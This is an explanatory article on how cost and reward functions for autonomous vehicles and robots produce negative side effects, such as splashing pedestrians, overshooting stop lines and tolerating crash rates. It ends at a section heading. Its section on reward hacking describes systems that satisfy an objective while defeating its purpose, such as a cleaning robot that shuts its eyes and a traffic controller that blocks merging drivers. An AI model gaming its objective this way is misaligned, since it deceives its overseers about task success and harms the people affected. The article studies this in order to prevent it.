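# Negative side effects in learned vehicle control: how the cost function shapes the way autonomous vehicles approach targets and people

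## What is a negative side effect, and how does a vehicle learn a controller?

A negative side effect is an undesired effect that an automated system has on its surroundings while it carries out its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a hypothetical autonomous car that was carefully designed to yield to pedestrians and obey traffic rules, but does not slow down for puddles and splashes people walking nearby. The car can do this without malfunctioning, because it minimises travel time and driving fast through the puddle is the best way to do that.

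The problem is worse when engineers train a controller instead of writing its rules by hand. Training is a search for behaviour that gets a good score, and whether a pedestrian's coat stays dry affects the outcome only if it affects the score.

### State, action, policy and cost

If a car chooses its acceleration ten times a second, the state is the description of the situation at one of those moments. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving planner whose state consists of the lanes, traffic lights and route, the positions, speeds and headings of nearby road users, any static objects, and the car's own motion. The action is what the car does next. In this planner, it is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration, which the simulator scales to the vehicle's range. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and in current work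 it is usually a neural network.

The cost function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the controller is meant to keep the total low. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed, and most driving papers use rewards. *ZAPS-DA* (2026), a study of smoother control, uses a simulator called MetaDrive that runs at ten decisions a second. MetaDrive's standard reward grows with progress along the road and with speed, adds 10 points for arrival, and subtracts 5 for a crash and 5 for leaving the road. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, add up weighted terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other matters. They draw the weights at random for each simulated car and give them to the policy as an input, so a single network can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights. The weight on an unwanted outcome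 is called its penalty weight, written λ.

One decision hardly matters by itself. A tenth of a second of braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.2 m/s off the speed and leaves the car about a centimetre behind where it would have been. Training therefore works on the expected total over a drive,

J = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later costs. *ZAPS-DA* sets it to 0.99. At ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds ahead then has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the weight of a crash now, and the 5-point penalty shrinks to 1.8 points at the moment of decision. *MILER* (2026), a project on driving in unstructured surroundings, sets γ to 1 in order to prevent hasty driving: a reward that comes late is then worth as much as one that comes early.

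Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes a two-step loop. First, the car drives in simulation while the program records the car's observations, actions and rewards. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions with better results than expected become more probable, and the loop starts again. After enough rounds, the policy converges, meaning that further training changes the car's behaviour little.

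Training can converge on a policy that is not the best one for its cost. For example, it can settle on a car that stands still, because a stationary car never hits anything. To prevent this, *MILER* starts with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speed and rough driving, and raises them to full strength over the first 2% of training.

### Effects that come in degrees

Much of the early work on side effects concerns objects that are either whole or broken. Driving is a continuous control problem, so its side effects can vary by degree. If a car brakes slightly earlier or slightly harder before a puddle, a nearby pedestrian gets slightly less wet.

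Suppose that the car travels at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), that the puddle is 14 metres long, that the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², and that each second of travel adds one unit to the cost, without discounting. To cross at 7 m/s, the car brakes for 3.5 seconds, takes 2 seconds to cross the puddle and accelerates for another 3.5 seconds. It spends 9 seconds on a stretch that takes 6.25 at full speed, so slowing down adds 2.75 units to the cost. Slowing by only 1 m/s adds 0.11 units, equivalent to about one tick of the control loop. Because time is the only term in the cost, even this small increase is enough that the optimal policy does not slow down at all. A designer who wanted the car to cross at 7 m/s could add a fixed penalty for exceeding that speed anywhere in the puddle, but the penalty would have to be more than 2.75 units to change the optimal policy. The designer would also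 have to choose the 7 m/s limit, since there is no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable speeds through the puddle.

### Indifference by omission

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general problem in the form that most later work has adopted. An objective function that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A system that optimises such a function may then cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task, such as a tenth of a second saved at a puddle. The paper's example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can penalise broken vases, but a room holds many other things the robot could damage, and nobody can list them all.

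Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, reproduced the effect in a small simulated room. The stated reward was only for reaching a purple door, and an agent following the optimal policy for that reward broke the vase in its path.

Amodei and colleagues argue that unlisted effects are more likely to be bad than good because the present state of the surroundings may already reflect what people want, so a disturbance will tend to make it worse. This argument applies only on average, and they concede that an effect everyone likes needs no avoiding. They want to prevent negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on people outside a transaction. The wet pedestrian suffers such a harm, since the passenger is the one who benefits from the seconds saved.

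*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the objective into two parts. The task part covers what the system is for, such as reaching the destination soon. The environment part covers how it should treat everything else, whatever the task. Designers get the task part roughly right because they have the task in mind when they write it. They tend to leave things out of the environment part because it has to cover everything that could go wrong beyond the task.

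Shah and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues both connect this to the frame problem, which researchers in logic-based AI described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. These rules alone do not imply that a red chair is still red after someone carries it into the garden. One must add rules stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position, and M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules. Logicians have more or less solved the technical problem with a default assumption that a property stays the same unless there is evidence of a change.

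A cost function also has a default, which is to give zero weight to any property without its own term, so the car can change that property without penalty. Impact penalties are meant to provide a more helpful default by penalizing the vehicle for changing the world relative to some baseline.

### Wrong cost, imperfect training or incomplete model

A car can behave badly for reasons other than an omission in the cost. To test whether the cost is responsible, Lindner and colleagues imagine an oracle that finds the optimal policy for the cost as written. If the undesired effect would still occur under that policy, the cost is at fault, and better training will not remove the effect. This is true of the puddle case, since the arithmetic above already assumed the optimal policy.

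If the effect would disappear, the fault lies in the training, as when a car stands still although its cost function favours driving. To show how much training can matter, Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network in two ways on the same records of human driving. They tested both versions on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of recorded driving, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The version trained to copy recorded actions one at a time scored 32.4, while the version trained in simulation to stay close to the recorded drive as a whole scored 86.5. Both methods aim to match the same human drivers, but they measure closeness differently, so the comparison does not isolate the search for an optimum. Copying does badly because small errors accumulate until the car is in situations that the records do not contain. Lindner and colleagues exclude effects of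 the learning algorithm from their definition of a side effect.

In the remaining case, the cost is sound but the car's model of the world is incomplete. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite autonomous cars in Boston that stopped in front of seagulls. The cars were meant to avoid hitting obstacles, but their model didn't include the fact that a bird moves away when a car edges forward, which the developers later added. The oracle test gives a clear answer here only if the oracle has an accurate model of the real street. The optimal policy on that street is to creep forward, but in a model where birds never move, it is to wait forever.

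The two papers would explain the puddle differently. Saisubramanian and colleagues blame the limited scope of the car's model, which doesn't include people's dislike of being splashed. By Lindner and colleagues' test, the fault is in the cost function. The second diagnosis is more useful to an engineer because it separates two repairs that could both be called fixing the "model": changing the cost function and changing the simulator. Simulating water perfectly won't help if the cost function has no term for splashing, and adding that term has no effect during training unless the simulator has puddles.

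### Kinds of side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties. Some of the driving examples below are theirs, and the rest are based on their definitions.

| Property | Range | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A splash; a failure to detect a construction worker's hand gestures |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A blocked driveway that the car can clear; an injury |
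| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | One wet street among several; puddles on every road to the destination |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Splashing in a rainy city; splashing in a dry one |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Spray at every fast crossing; a cyclist who swerves on some close passes |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A pedestrian in view of the cameras; a driver who brakes beyond sensor range |
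| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Waiting for seagulls; splashing |

The remedy for a side effect depends on its severity. For safety-critical effects, developers typically redesign the model and evaluate it extensively before the cars return to the road. They would be unlikely to withdraw cars for splashing pedestrians, so they need a way to adjust the behaviour while the cars are in service. Observability is also complicated, because a camera may record the spray and the pedestrian without anything in the software marking the event as bad. Effects that don't interfere with the task are the hardest to notice at design time. A car that stops for a seagull arrives late, which prompts an investigation, but splashing a pedestrian causes no delay that would prompt one.

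### Side effects and reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. A pure hack leaves the task undone. A pure side effect occurs when the system does the task properly but harms something else along the way, as with the car, which does arrive sooner. Both faults lie in the objective, so both survive the oracle test. Lindner and colleagues define side effects broadly enough to include exploiting a game's scoring.

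On the road, a reward hack is often also a negative side effect, because the controller raises its score by interfering with other people. For example, a controller rewarded for the average speed on a main road can raise that average by keeping cars from merging. This is a hack because the score no longer measures good traffic flow, and it also has a side effect, since drivers are left stuck on the slip road.

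### Two senses of "approach"

Approach behaviour is how a vehicle's speed, distance and path change as it nears a target or another road user. The cost function normally has a term for reaching a target, such as a stop line, a parking space or a gap in traffic. For another road user, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a cyclist ahead, it may penalise only collisions, as in the MetaDrive reward, so every distance greater than zero scores the same.

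A single manoeuvre can be an approach in both senses. Suppose two cars approach the same stop line at 14 m/s, with a pedestrian waiting to cross just beyond it. One brakes at 4 m/s² over the last 24.5 metres and the other at 1.5 m/s² over the last 65. Both stop on the line without touching anyone. But thirty metres from the line, the first car is still going 14 m/s while the second has slowed to 9.5, and the pedestrian has to judge from a car's speed whether it will stop.

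## How does the cost function shape the approach to a target?

Suppose a car stands 50 metres before a stop line and should come to rest on it. The road is straight and level, and the only control is acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. Let x be the car's position relative to the line, starting at −50 and positive beyond the line. Let v be its speed and a its acceleration. Control engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration once gives the speed and integrating it twice gives the position. The model leaves out tyres, gears and delays, so one can calculate its optimal policies exactly. Since these policies are calculated without training, any odd behaviour in them must come from the cost function.

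### A quadratic cost

The textbook cost function adds up three squares over time:

J = ∫ (q·x² + p·v² + r·a²) dt

The weight q penalises distance from the line, p penalises speed, and r penalises hard acceleration and braking. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such weights as tuning knobs. In their steering example, a larger weight on steering changes makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift a little from its path. They suggest that an automated taxi could put more weight on comfort and an automated ambulance could keep a wider margin from pedestrians.

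To find the optimal policy, let V(x, v) be the lowest cost that the car can still achieve from position x and speed v. If the car drives optimally, V falls at exactly the rate at which the car incurs cost, and with any other acceleration it falls more slowly than that. This gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

0 = min over a of [q·x² + p·v² + r·a² + (∂V/∂x)·v + (∂V/∂v)·a]

Tedrake (2009), in *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem*, solves the general linear problem by guessing that V is quadratic too. For the car, the guess is V = A·x² + 2B·x·v + C·v². The bracket is then smallest at a = −(B·x + C·v)/r. With this acceleration the bracket must equal zero for every x and v, which requires B² = qr, C² = r(p + 2B) and A = BC/r. The optimal policy is therefore

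a = −√(q/r)·x − √(p/r + 2√(q/r))·v

If all three weights are 1, the formula gives a = −x − √3·v. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) checks this law against the same equation.

The first term pulls the car towards the line like a spring, and the second resists its motion like a damper. A weight on a damped spring swings past its resting point if its damping ratio ζ is below 1. Released from rest at a ratio of 1 or more, it settles without crossing. For the car, the ratio is

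ζ = ½·√(2 + p/√(qr))

With p = 0, ζ is 0.707 for every choice of q and r. A system with that ratio overshoots by a fraction e^(−π) of the starting distance, about 4.3%, so the car crosses the line by 2.2 metres before it backs up. Changing q/r changes how quickly this happens but not how far the car overshoots. Halving the manoeuvre's duration requires multiplying q/r by 16, which quadruples the accelerations.

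The optimal path overshoots the line because avoiding the overshoot would add more cost than it removes. With q = 0.0016 and r = 1, the optimal path has a total cost of 28.3, compared with 30.0 (6% more) for a similar path that never crosses the line. The cost function penalises a two-metre error less than 0.2% as much as a 50-metre error, and it applies the same penalty on either side of the line. The pedestrian crossing is only on one side, so a car that stops two metres over the line may be standing in the crossing, while one that stops two metres short delays nobody on foot.

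The overshoot disappears only when p is at least 2√(qr), which is 0.08 with these numbers. At p = 0, the car peaks at 4.6 m/s after 5.6 seconds, crosses the line at 0.9 m/s after 16.7 seconds and stops 5.5 seconds later. At p = 0.08, it peaks at 3.7 m/s and takes 29 seconds to get within a metre of the line, where it is moving at 0.17 m/s. In theory it never reaches the line, because its speed shrinks as the remaining distance does. The slower approach is better for a pedestrian in the crossing but worse for the drivers queuing behind, whose waiting time is also missing from the cost.

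Discounting makes the optimal overshoot larger. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the optimal car with p = 0 goes 5.6 metres over the line instead of 2.2. The overshoot comes more than 20 seconds after the start, and a cost at 20 seconds has only 13% of the weight of an immediate one. The threshold for p does not change, so setting p = 0.08 would still prevent overshoot. With p = 0, a designer who relied on the familiar 4.3% figure would underestimate the overshoot by more than three metres.

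### Minimum time

Suppose the cost is only the time the car takes to stop on the line, and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The optimal policy is to accelerate as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible, which engineers call bang-bang control. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) gives the solution from any starting state.

A car braking at 2 m/s² from speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop, so it must begin braking when v² equals four times the remaining distance. Accelerating at 2 m/s² from rest, it reaches 10 m/s after 5 seconds and 25 metres. It then needs exactly the remaining 25 metres to stop, and the whole manoeuvre takes 10 seconds.

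Now suppose wet brakes slow the car at 1.8 m/s², 10% less than the 2 m/s² used by the controller. From 10 m/s, the car needs 100/3.6 = 27.8 metres to stop. It crosses the line at 3.2 m/s and stops 2.8 metres beyond it. Feedback cannot correct the error because the controller is already applying full braking. Tedrake points out that a system going too fast for its brakes should still brake, but it will overshoot and have to come back.

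If the controller had accounted for the weaker brakes, it would have started braking 1.3 metres earlier and arrived about 0.3 seconds later. The optimal policy leaves no such margin because it would delay arrival and the cost function does not reward it. The quadratic policy with p = 0.08 has a large, unintended margin. It never brakes harder than 0.27 m/s², so it can command more braking when the brakes underperform, and with the same 10% loss the car overshoots the line by only about 4 millimetres.

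This table compares the three policies when the brakes work as expected. The quadratic policies use q = 0.0016 and r = 1, so they also start with an acceleration of exactly 2 m/s².

| Distance before the line | Quadratic, p = 0 | Quadratic, p = 0.08 | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 4.4 m/s | 3.1 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 2.9 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.1 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
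| 1 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| At the line | 0.9 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Hardest braking | 0.4 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

Ten metres before the line, the minimum-time car is travelling four times as fast as the car with p = 0.08, so a waiting pedestrian has much less reason to expect it to stop.

### Absolute-value, saturating and goal-only costs

Designers can also change how the cost grows with distance. An absolute-value cost adds |x| per second, so each extra metre from the line raises the rate by the same amount. A saturating cost grows near the line and levels off further away. For example, 1 − exp(−x²/50) reaches 86% of its maximum at 10 metres. A goal-only cost is 0 when the car is at rest on the line and 1 everywhere else. Tedrake notes that minimising this last cost is the minimum-time problem, since adding up 1 per second until arrival gives the arrival time.

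All these functions lead to the same behaviour if the car must not cross the line and the cost depends only on its distance from the line. The minimum-time path keeps the car as close to the line at every moment as it can be while still able to stop, so it minimizes any cost that grows with distance. The shape of the function matters when the car is free to cross, or when the cost includes a competing term such as comfort.

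If the car may cross and then reverse, braking slightly late brings it closer to the line during most of the approach, at the price of going too far at the end. With acceleration again limited to 2 m/s² and no penalty on speed or effort, the best moment to brake under each cost gives these overshoots:

| Cost per second | Optimal overshoot from 50 m |
|---|---|
| Squared distance, x² | 2.9 m |
| Saturating, 1 − exp(−x²/50) | 1.5 m |
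| Absolute distance, \|x\| | 0.7 m |
| Goal-only | 0 |

Squaring the distance makes the overshoot large because it gives heavy weight to the time the car spends far away. The goal-only cost allows no overshoot because it penalises a car that is nearly on the line as much as one 50 metres away.

Without discounting, an absolute-value penalty on speed does not slow the car, however large the penalty is. If the cost is q·|x| + p·|v|, the speed term adds up to p times the distance travelled, or 50p, at any speed on a path that does not turn back. The penalty does discourage crossing the line and reversing. With discounting, it can keep the car from moving, because postponing the journey reduces the discounted speed penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the optimal car never sets off once p exceeds about 10q, so a small change in p near that threshold can replace a fast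 approach with none.

Saturating and goal-only costs have good optima, but these are hard to find by trial and error. At 50 metres, the saturating cost is about 2 × 10⁻²² below its maximum. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this difference away, so a car that moves one metre closer gets the same score. With a goal-only cost, a car that drives at random will almost never stop exactly on the line and learn that doing so is good.

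### What training adds

All the overshoots described so far occur under optimal policies. Engel and Babuška's *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, presented at the 2014 world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, reports what happens when a learning algorithm has to find the policy. A motorised robot arm had to swing a small weight from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. The controller set the motor voltage every 0.02 seconds, each trial lasted 2 seconds, and the algorithm learned over 200 trials. Engel and Babuška repeated the experiment 50 times for each of three reward functions. The first penalised squared errors in angle and speed, with weights of 5 and 0.1; the second penalised absolute errors; and the third penalised the square roots of the errors.

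They put no penalty on voltage. The arm needs voltage to hold the weight up against gravity, so penalising it would make it optimal for the arm to sag a little below the target. They removed that source of error, and yet with the squared reward the arm moved quickly towards the target and then stopped short of it. These are the average errors over the last half second of each experiment:

| Reward function | Mean final error | Share of the 90° movement |
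|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.142 rad (8.1°) | 9% |
| Absolute value | 0.045 rad (2.6°) | 3% |
| Square root | 0.249 rad (14.3°) | 16% |

Engel and Babuška blame the combination of a squared reward and discounting. In a typical run, the first ten or so of the 100 time steps contributed more than 90% of the total penalty under the squared reward, against about 60% under the absolute-value reward. A small error at the end adds little at each step, and discounting keeps the total small however long the error lasts. They illustrate this with one policy that slows down early and ends with a large error, and another that reaches the target. The first policy scores higher under the discounted reward, and would still do so in a longer trial.

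This comparison shows that a policy with a permanent error can beat one particular policy without it, but not that a permanent error is optimal. Suppose the arm has stopped a few degrees from the target and then starts creeping towards it at a low speed s. The speed penalty is proportional to s², while the reduction in the angle penalty is proportional to s. For a small enough s the reduction is larger, whatever the weights and the discount factor, so creeping at that speed beats standing still. With weights of 5 and 0.1, no discounting and a strong enough motor, the best policy would close more than 99% of the gap within a second.

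By the oracle test from the previous section, the permanent error is a fault of the training. The reward still matters because it determines how strong a signal the algorithm gets about the last few degrees. The squared reward makes that signal weak compared with the penalties for the initial swing, so the algorithm stops improving before it corrects those last few degrees.

The square-root reward complicates this explanation because it produced the worst average result despite putting the most emphasis on small errors. In some experiments the final error was negligible, and in others the arm kept oscillating or stopped in the wrong place. Engel and Babuška could not say why learning was unstable. The absolute-value reward was the best compromise in their experiments, although performance during training took 60 seconds to rise, compared with 20 for the squared reward. They used one algorithm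 on one arm, so the numbers do not transfer to a car.

### Costs that count only some moments

The integrals above include the cost at every instant of the approach, whereas a computer adds up the cost at a finite number of moments. *A Lifting Approach to Learning-Based Self-Triggered Control with Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) studies a controller that determines those moments itself, to reduce communication with the vehicle. At each update, the controller receives the vehicle's state and sets a speed, a turning rate and the time until the next update. The vehicle holds the speed and turning rate constant in between. The vehicle's dynamics are learned from recorded drives by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then adjusts the controller's policy to lower the predicted cost.

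In a test of the method, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target on a map with five obstacles. The cost near the target had the same saturating form as the example above. Obstacles added similar bumps with a height of 50, compared with a depth of 1 for the dip at the target. Another term, weighted by λ, penalized the controller for short intervals between updates. The intervals between updates could range from 0.02 to 0.8 seconds.

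In the first version, the program added up the cost only at the updates, and the trained vehicle drove straight through an obstacle. The large obstacle penalty had no effect because the vehicle was inside the obstacle only between two updates. In the second version, the program also evaluated the cost at four evenly spaced points between updates, which allowed the policy to avoid the obstacles. Under the oracle test, the first failure is a fault of the cost, since an optimal policy could also hit things between updates without penalty. The extra points shorten the gaps between checks but do not eliminate them. With updates 0.8 seconds apart, the checks are 0.16 seconds apart, and a car at 10 m/s travels 1.6 metres in that time, which is more than the width of a pedestrian.

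Summing the cost over updates also changed how the vehicle behaved near the target. With λ = 0, the controller chose long intervals at the start and very short ones as the vehicle arrived. Wang and colleagues explain that early in the drive, the controller can lower the total by making fewer updates. Near the target, it kept the cost down by adjusting the interval instead of the speed and turning rate. This probably worked because, at the same speed, a vehicle travels only a fortieth as far in 0.02 seconds as in 0.8, so with short intervals every counted position is close to the target even if the vehicle has hardly slowed down. The designers wanted the vehicle to settle at the target, but their cost function rewarded a series of readings taken near it.

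A small positive λ reduced the problem, but too large a λ interfered with training by making it difficult for the algorithm to learn an effective controller. The evidence comes from a handful of simulated runs on one map, so it shows what can happen but gives little indication of how often.

### A penalty for hitting an obstacle

Teodorescu and Carlson (2022), in *AssistMe*, computed a policy instead of learning one by trial and error. Their system helps the user of a powered wheelchair avoid obstacles by reducing the speed that the user requests with the joystick. They rejected reinforcement learning because it needs too many training runs and has to try unsafe actions. They used policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy in a known model and improves it. The resulting policy covers every combination of distance and speed on a grid. Computing it took about 24 hours on a laptop,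 and the average cost had almost stopped changing after four rounds. Any peculiarity in the policy therefore comes from the cost function, the model or the coarseness of the grid.

The model includes three versions of a random driver. An expert steers clear of the obstacle, a "naughty child" accelerates towards it, and a "blind driver" behaves as if it were not there. At first the cost was only time, so the map gave the expected number of seconds until the chair stopped safely near the obstacle. The optimal policy was bang-bang, as for the car at the stop line. In this version the edge of the grid acted like a padded wall, which stopped the chair without damage or extra cost.

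They then multiplied the cost of each time step by a large factor β whenever the chair was at the obstacle and still moving forward, or at the far end of the sensor's range and still moving backward. The cost rose sharply in the states from which the chair would hit the obstacle, which made the dangerous region easy to see on the map. For the car in the stop-line example, this region includes all speeds above 10 m/s at 25 metres and above 2 m/s at one metre. A hard limit based on braking distance would exclude the same states.

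The second, unwelcome change was that the values also rose in states where the chair was in no immediate danger, presumably because the random driver might still carry it into the wall later. At its top speed of 0.54 m/s, the chair crosses the sensor's range of 2.83 metres in about 5.2 seconds, but the new map gave values at least twice as high, so they could no longer be read as seconds. Teodorescu and Carlson therefore used the map with the penalty to mark out the region where the system may operate, and the map without it to decide how much to slow the chair there.

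Gerdes and Thornton warn that a penalty orders of magnitude larger than the other costs may also make the optimisation poorly conditioned and produce abrupt or extreme control inputs.

Teodorescu and Carlson tested the wheelchair system with four able-bodied researchers who had experience driving the chair. Each drove a course between cardboard boxes once without help, once with an older rule-based system and once with the new system. Their score was their time plus 5 seconds for each collision.

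| Condition | Mean time | Collisions in four runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 112 s | 2 | 115 s |
| Rule-based system | 150 s | 1 | 151 s |
| New system | 137 s | 0 | 137 s |

The new system scored better than the old one, but both scored worse than no assistance. The differences in score were statistically significant, but the differences in collisions were not, and according to the study's discussion, the absence of collisions with the new system may have been luck. The ranking also depends on the penalty of five seconds per collision, which came from the rules of circuit racing and may be reasonable for hitting a cardboard box but not a person's leg. Without assistance, drivers had one collision for every two runs and finished about 25 seconds sooner than with the new system, so a penalty above roughly 50 seconds per collision would have put the new system first.

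## What do published driving rewards leave out?

The cost functions in the previous section had at most three terms and a single target. Researchers who train cars in simulated traffic use longer ones. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and looked closely at ten published between 2017 and 2020. Only one of the ten gave its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions in full, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other nine research teams for the missing details.

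They applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for driving habits as well as outcomes | 13 of 19 |
| Wrong order of preference | A worse drive outscores a better one | 7 of the 9 that could be tested |
| Undesired risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even at a high crash rate | All 9 |
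| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in trained cars that earns points | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term | All 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the car behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

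To find missing attributes, Knox and colleagues checked the ten rewards against a list of eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and things outside the car. Progress, time and collisions were the most common in the rewards. They call this check highly subjective because nobody has settled what a complete list would contain.

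### Points for driving habits

Reward shaping gives points for behaviour the designer expects to lead to good results, so that the algorithm gets useful feedback before it has learned to complete a trip. Some of the 13 shaped rewards gave points for overtaking, and others subtracted points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. The habits these rewards encourage usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

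A reward term for an outcome people want, such as saving fuel, can also conflict with safety. It discourages acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that this conflict is harmless if the weights are right, because the penalty for the crash then far outweighs the penalty for using fuel. Staying in the centre of the lane, by contrast, has no value of its own, so a car that gives up safety for it gets nothing useful in return.

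Some forms of shaping provably leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. To use them, a designer has to write the shaping terms separately from the true reward. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaped rewards did so. The one loophole in the audit also came from shaping. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car in a racing game, reported that it missed the best racing line partly because their reward kept it in the middle of the track.

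### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine testable rewards.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 gave one point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It subtracted 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, the same number of points the car earned for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car on a 1 km trip would score 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

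Crashing is still not optimal, since arriving scores twice as much. The problem arises when the car cannot drive safely, because of fog or poor training, and the reward still favours setting off. Most of the penalty for a crash is also indirect, because the crash ends the drive and the car earns nothing for the remaining distance. The car loses 500 points this way if it crashes at the halfway mark but only 1 point if it crashes a metre before the destination, so the incentive to avoid a collision is weakest as the car pulls up to the kerb.

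These totals leave out discounting, although training in nearly all the papers used it. Discounting would favor the crash even more under a reward like CARLA's, because the points for progress come first and the crash penalty comes last.

### The indifference point

The third check asks how often a car may crash before driving scores worse than staying parked. Let G be the total reward for a drive, and let p be the share of drives that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. Driving and parking have equal value when

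G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

This value of p is the indifference point. Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful drives per crash:

p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

A successful drive covers the whole route, and one that ends in a crash covers half of it. The distance per collision at the indifference point is therefore the route length times (p/(1 − p) + ½).

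Suppose a 1 km trip scores 0 for staying parked, +10 for arriving and −95 for crashing halfway. The ratio is 95/10, or 9.5 successes per crash, so p is about 0.905. The 9.5 km of successful trips plus the half kilometre before the crash gives one collision per 10 km. A car that crashes slightly less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked, even though −95 looks severe next to +10. The next table changes only the crash score.

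| Distance per collision at the indifference point | Crash score |
|---|---|
| 1 km | −5 |
| 10 km | −95 |
| 2,000 km | −19,995 |
| 75,000 km | −749,995 |
| 1,000,000 km | −9,999,995 |

Only two of the nine rewards gave the crash a lower score than parking, so the calculation was needed only for those two. The result was 0.11 km per collision for a reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections, and 1.02 km for *LeTS-Drive*, a system for driving through crowds. The audit's appendix prints a crash score of −515.71 for *LeTS-Drive*, but the published 1.02 km follows from a score of about −2,342. The reward function listed in the appendix produces this second score, since it subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v.

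Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. Even under the *LeTS-Drive* reward, a policy would count as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, which is roughly one collision per 2,000 km. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would travel about 75,000 km per collision. The calculation needed assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but errors in these would have to be enormous to close the gap.

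A crash score of −10 million is less strange if the points are money, as Knox and colleagues suggest they could be. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $10, a crash score of −10 million means that every collision costs $10 million, nearly the value of one life. Most collisions kill nobody, so a designer working in dollars would probably choose a smaller penalty and would have to defend the crash rate it implies.

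### The objection that the car will not move

A large crash penalty can teach a car to stand still. Early in training, a policy might crash on one drive in ten. If each crash scores −10 million, the policy averages about −1 million per drive, while parking scores 0. Parking is the better choice at that skill level, so the algorithm learns to keep the car parked, and the car then gets no driving practice from which to improve.

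Knox and colleagues reply that the training method should solve this problem. A fixed penalty small enough for a beginner is too small for a competent driver and understates how bad a crash is. They propose setting the true penalty by the risk that people would accept in the real world, then either starting from a policy that already drives well or starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Because the penalty ends at its true value, the final optimum is unaffected. They did not test this in the audit and list it as future work. *MILER* raises its penalties on a similar schedule.

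### How missing terms change an approach

Most of the omissions in the audit concern how the car behaves as it approaches a stop or a gap, and few concern collisions. Some simple examples show the effect of leaving out this approach behavior.

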